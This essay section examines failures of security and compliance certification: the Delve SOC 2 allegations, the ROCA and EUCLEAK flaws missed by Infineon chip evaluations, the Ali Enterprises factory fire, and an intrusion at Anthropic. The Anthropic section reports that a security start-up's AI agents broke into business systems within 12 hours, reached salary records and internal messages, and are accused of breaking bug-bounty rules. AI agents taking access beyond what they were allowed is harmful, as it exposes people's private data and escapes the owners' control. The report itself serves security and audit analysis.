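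A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's security controls. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) stresses that the report is an attestation, not a certification. A certified public accountant (CPA) signs it, and it provides the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. No accreditation body oversees the work. State boards license the accountants, and firms review one another under a programme run by the AICPA, the accountants' professional body.

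The company being examined describes its own system. The accountant must design and run the tests, then write the results and the opinion. In March 2026 an anonymous customer of Delve alleged that Delve also wrote the accountants' part and that audit firms signed it without checking (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

The allegation rests mainly on a leaked Delve spreadsheet with links to customers' draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for ISO/IEC 27001. Some drafts contained test results and a favourable opinion before the customer had described its system. Others contained gibberish such as "sdf" where the company's name should be, which suggests that a program had filled in a template.

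All but one of the 494 reports shared a sentence about endpoint security. That is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because companies may describe their systems with a common template. The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports stated that the company had had no security incidents, no significant changes in key personnel and no departing customers during the period. Suppose each company had a 90% chance of keeping every customer for those months, independently of the others. The chance that all 259 did so would be

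0.9²⁵⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹²

or about one in 700 billion. Even if each company's chance was 99%, the result would be about 7%. The statement about security incidents also had the same word missing in every report.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the central charge. Delve says it gives customers a draft to edit, and licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It expects reports to overlap because many customers adopt the same controls. This defence would be convincing if the final reports differed from the drafts, but DeepDelver compared the two for a company called Ziina and found that only the auditor's digital signature was new. DeepDelver reports the same for Cluely and all the other companies in the spreadsheet. Customers who kept both versions could easily check this.

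| Matter | What Delve has acknowledged | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The leak | A document with links to draft audit reports was publicly accessible | Whether the cause was human error, as the chief executive first told customers, or a cyberattack, as he said later |
| Draft reports | Customers received drafts through Delve | Who wrote the auditors' conclusions, and whether the auditors tested anything before signing |
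| Board minutes and policies | Delve supplied templates | Whether it encouraged customers to adopt minutes of meetings that never took place |
| Audit firms | Delve is removing firms that do not meet its standards | Whether those firms approved reports without checking them |

In the later *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, says he believes an attacker bought the company's product under false pretences, stole data and used it in a smear campaign. He also concedes that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", and says it has halted any automation that interacts with audit workflows. Delve has offered customers free repeat audits. A bad motive on the attacker's part would be a reason to check the files for tampering, but it would not explain why genuine reports had identical test results.

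DeepDelver is an interested witness too. DeepDelver admits that their company adopted minutes of a board meeting that never happened, won business with exaggerated security claims and kept quiet about it. These admissions harm DeepDelver, so they are more believable than the accusations about what Delve's managers knew.

DeepDelver also reports that a director of one certification firm offered an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report for less than $2,000 together, but DeepDelver did not publish the messages behind this claim. If the offer was real, the price would cover less than two auditor days at a hypothetical $1,000 a day, while Sensiba's table for AI audits starts at 3.5 days for the smallest developer. The old audits in Gujarat had the same warning sign, since they were priced below the cost of the measurements.

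### Were AI certificates involved?

None of the leaked files that DeepDelver describes are for ISO/IEC 42001, and the author and collaborators had no access to that part of Delve's platform. Delve advertises help with the standard and promises compliance "in days, not months", but the timetable on the same page adds up to two to five weeks, including one to three weeks for the audit.

There is therefore no evidence that the affair involved any ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the leaked files are only weak evidence against it. They came from a single spreadsheet of SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 work, and Delve may have kept records for other standards elsewhere. Delve calls the auditors in its network "accredited". If a Delve customer presents an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the checks described earlier would show whether the certifier's accreditation covers AI.

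### What the authorities have done about Delve

The AICPA has responded to the general problem without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a firm's SOC 2 engagements do not meet professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical. Accountants who review another firm's work often cannot detect this from a single file. The new guidance suggests that when reviewers see signs of risk, they compare about five engagements led by different partners. Comparing two of the leaked reports would have raised questions even if each looked ordinary on its own.

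Since 1 June 2026, AICPA staff have planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early. AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also treats the hours spent on a SOC 2 engagement as a risk factor. In October, AICPA opened a consultation on the SOC 2 criteria, as Umesh reported in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026). Better criteria could improve honest audits but would not stop an accountant from signing without testing.

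Another weak point is the relationship between audit firms and the software companies that bring them clients. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* identifies undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats to an auditor's independence in these arrangements. KPMG sells audits and has a reason to criticise cheap competitors, but the concern follows from the incentives, because an audit firm that gets hundreds of clients through one software company would lose far more by offending that company than by offending any single client.

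Courts have barely addressed the question. In spring 2026, attackers breached Mercor, which provides training data to AI developers, through LiteLLM, a piece of software it used (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance blog, lists five lawsuits over the breach and describes a class action that connects the breach to Delve. One of the first complaints, *Deboni v. Mercor.io*, names only Mercor as a defendant. To blame the breach on a bad audit, the plaintiffs would have to show that a good audit would have prevented it.

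No court appears to have ruled on DeepDelver's allegations, nor does any accreditation body appear to have announced a sanction. But Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, quietly dropped the company, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

The accountant Oliver writes in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that it is unclear who is supposed to check SOC 2 reports on private companies. Oliver did not verify the allegations, but compares them with the case of BF Borgers, an audit firm that American regulators charged with fabricating documentation behind more than 1,500 filings. Inspectors had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 BF Borgers audits they examined. Inspections can therefore find bad work without stopping it if nobody acts on the findings.

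IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises companies to get written confirmation that their auditors designed and carried out their own tests. Customers can do this without waiting for a regulator. A dishonest auditor might still sign such a statement, but a court could then punish the auditor for that specific lie.

### Chips that passed dozens of evaluations

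The German manufacturer Infineon makes security chips for identity cards, passports and login tokens. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified many of them under the Common Criteria, after laboratories licensed by the office had examined them at some of the highest assurance levels. The evaluations missed two serious flaws, which went undetected for years, though nobody accuses the evaluators of dishonesty.

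A team led by researchers in Brno disclosed the first, known as ROCA, in October 2017. Nemec and colleagues explain in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that an RSA key is secure only if nobody can find the two large prime numbers whose product is public. To save time, Infineon's software chose only primes p of the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

M is a fixed product of many small primes, so only k and a vary. For a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits, but k and a together have only 99, so an attacker has far fewer primes to consider. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key, a common strength at the time, would take at most about 100 years on a single processor core, or about five weeks on 1,000 cores.

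The flaw had been in Infineon's software since 2012 at the latest and affected tens of millions of devices, including roughly 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The researchers could find it without confidential documents because it left a pattern in the public keys that the chips produced.

Patel names ROCA among the critical flaws found in products with high-assurance certificates. Patel also writes that American evaluations require an assessment of the physical noise source that supplies a device's random numbers. Infineon's chips could have passed this assessment despite ROCA, because the flaw was in the software, which discarded most of the randomness when it constructed the primes.

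The second flaw, EUCLEAK, affected a different kind of key. Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab disclosed it in September 2024. When a device signs data by the method called ECDSA, it uses a new secret number k each time. Anyone who learns k for one signature can calculate the private key d from the signature's two public parts, r and s, and the digest h of the signed message:

d = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)

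Infineon's software took slightly different times to perform one calculation on a secret number, and the differences appeared in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Roche used these differences to extract a key from a YubiKey, a popular login token. An attacker needs to obtain the token, open it and use equipment costing about €11,000, so most owners face little risk. But chips at this assurance level are supposed to withstand skilled attackers with laboratory equipment.

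Roche counts about 80 evaluations over 14 years that failed to notice the flaw. If each had had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it is

0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7%

The evaluations were probably far from independent of one another, because laboratories can reuse results from earlier evaluations of the same component and tend to run similar tests. Eighty passes were therefore much weaker evidence than they looked, and the same could be true of a long series of surveillance audits by one certifier.

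The certificates covered the cryptographic software, so both flaws were within their scope. The certificates were still not false, because a Common Criteria certificate does not guarantee that a product has no vulnerabilities, as Patel points out. Neither a laboratory nor the German authority appears to have been publicly sanctioned. Gemalto, which supplied Estonia's cards, agreed in 2021 to pay the state €2.2 million to settle a dispute over them.

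These evaluators had design documents and spent months on laboratory tests, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has only days and does not have to test anything. A certificate for an AI management system is therefore much weaker evidence that the product has no hidden fault.

### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, more than 250 people died in a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan. About three weeks earlier, the factory had obtained certification to SA8000, a standard for working conditions. SA8000 covers pay, working hours, child labour, and health and safety, including fire precautions.

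The Italian certification body RINA issued the certificate, but a Pakistani subcontractor, RI&CA, had carried out the audit. RINA was accredited by Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), an American body that began as part of the organisation that owns the standard. Only RI&CA's auditors had to inspect the exits. RINA was supposed to check that RI&CA was competent, and SAAS was supposed to check that RINA was.

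Many victims were trapped behind barred windows and locked doors. In 2020 a Pakistani court found that the fire was arson, connected with an attempt to extort money from the owners. But an SA8000 auditor was there to check whether workers could escape a fire, whatever its cause. Someone might have locked a door after the auditors left, but barred windows and too few exits would have been much harder to hide.

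After the fire, RINA stopped issuing SA8000 certificates in Pakistan but continued to certify factories elsewhere. KiK, the German retailer that bought most of the factory's output, agreed in 2016 to pay about $5 million in further compensation. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which supports the victims' families, reports that RINA took part in mediation in Italy but then refused to sign an agreement to pay $400,000. The assessors apparently paid nothing in either this case or that of Estonia's cards, although a company in the supply chain did in both.

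### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported that month that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which Cathedral disputes.

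In January 2025, Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, an ANAB-accredited certifier. These certificates usually last three years, so it would still have been valid in October 2026 unless Schellman had suspended or withdrawn it. Anthropic has also listed ISO/IEC 27001 certification and SOC 2 reports among its credentials.

The intrusion has little to do with the AI certificate, because the agents belonged to the attackers, not Anthropic. ISO/IEC 42001 covers security risks to a company's own AI systems, so the intrusion would be more relevant if the attackers had altered training data or copied a model.

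ISO/IEC 27001 is more relevant because it covers access to information and the risks of relying on suppliers. However, the certificate may cover only the commercial AI service and not the systems involved. A breach also does not prove that a company failed to meet the standard, because the standard requires companies to manage risks and respond to incidents, and no company can prevent every attack. A customer could ask Anthropic whether the affected software was in scope and what the next surveillance audit found.

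Nothing reported so far suggests that Schellman did its work badly. A researcher who counted this as an incident at an ISO/IEC 42001-certified company would be blaming the certificate for something it was never meant to control.

### Where the checks failed, and whether ISO/IEC 42006 would help

| Case | Where the check failed | Was the problem in scope? | Would rules like those in ISO/IEC 42006 have prevented it? |
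|---|---|---|---|
| Delve, if the allegations are true | Accountants signed conclusions that someone else had written | Yes | Only with enforcement, since the accountants' own rules already forbade it |
| Infineon's chips | Laboratories tested the software and missed the flaws | Yes | No, because they do not require product tests |
| Ali Enterprises | The subcontractor's auditors missed or ignored the danger, and RINA accepted their work | Yes | Possibly, because they ban outsourcing |
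| Anthropic | There is no known failure by the AI certifier | Not in the AI certificate's, as far as is known | No |

The ban on outsourcing is the rule most relevant to any of these cases. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier in RINA's position could not have handed the audit to another firm. It could still have hired the same local auditors as freelancers, but it would have had to evaluate each one's competence itself and, under ISO/IEC 17021-1, have someone watch them at work. These checks might have exposed careless auditors, but they would not necessarily have revealed the locked doors in Karachi, because the observer might have watched the auditors at another factory.

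The rules on audit time and records would make fraud more laborious in a case like Delve's. A certifier would have to invent several days of interviews and samples for each client, and keep the invented records consistent in case an assessor asked for them. Accreditation assessors would also occasionally watch its auditors at work. An unaccredited certifier could ignore all of these rules.

Accreditation assessors could easily copy the AICPA's remedy. They could compare ten of a certifier's ISO/IEC 42001 audit reports for identical findings, instead of examining client files one at a time. A real report on Larkfield would mention particular releases, validation records and people. Software can now easily vary the wording of false reports, so matching sentences will become a less reliable sign of fraud. Assessors would do better to pick someone from the list of people interviewed and ask them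 what the auditor asked.
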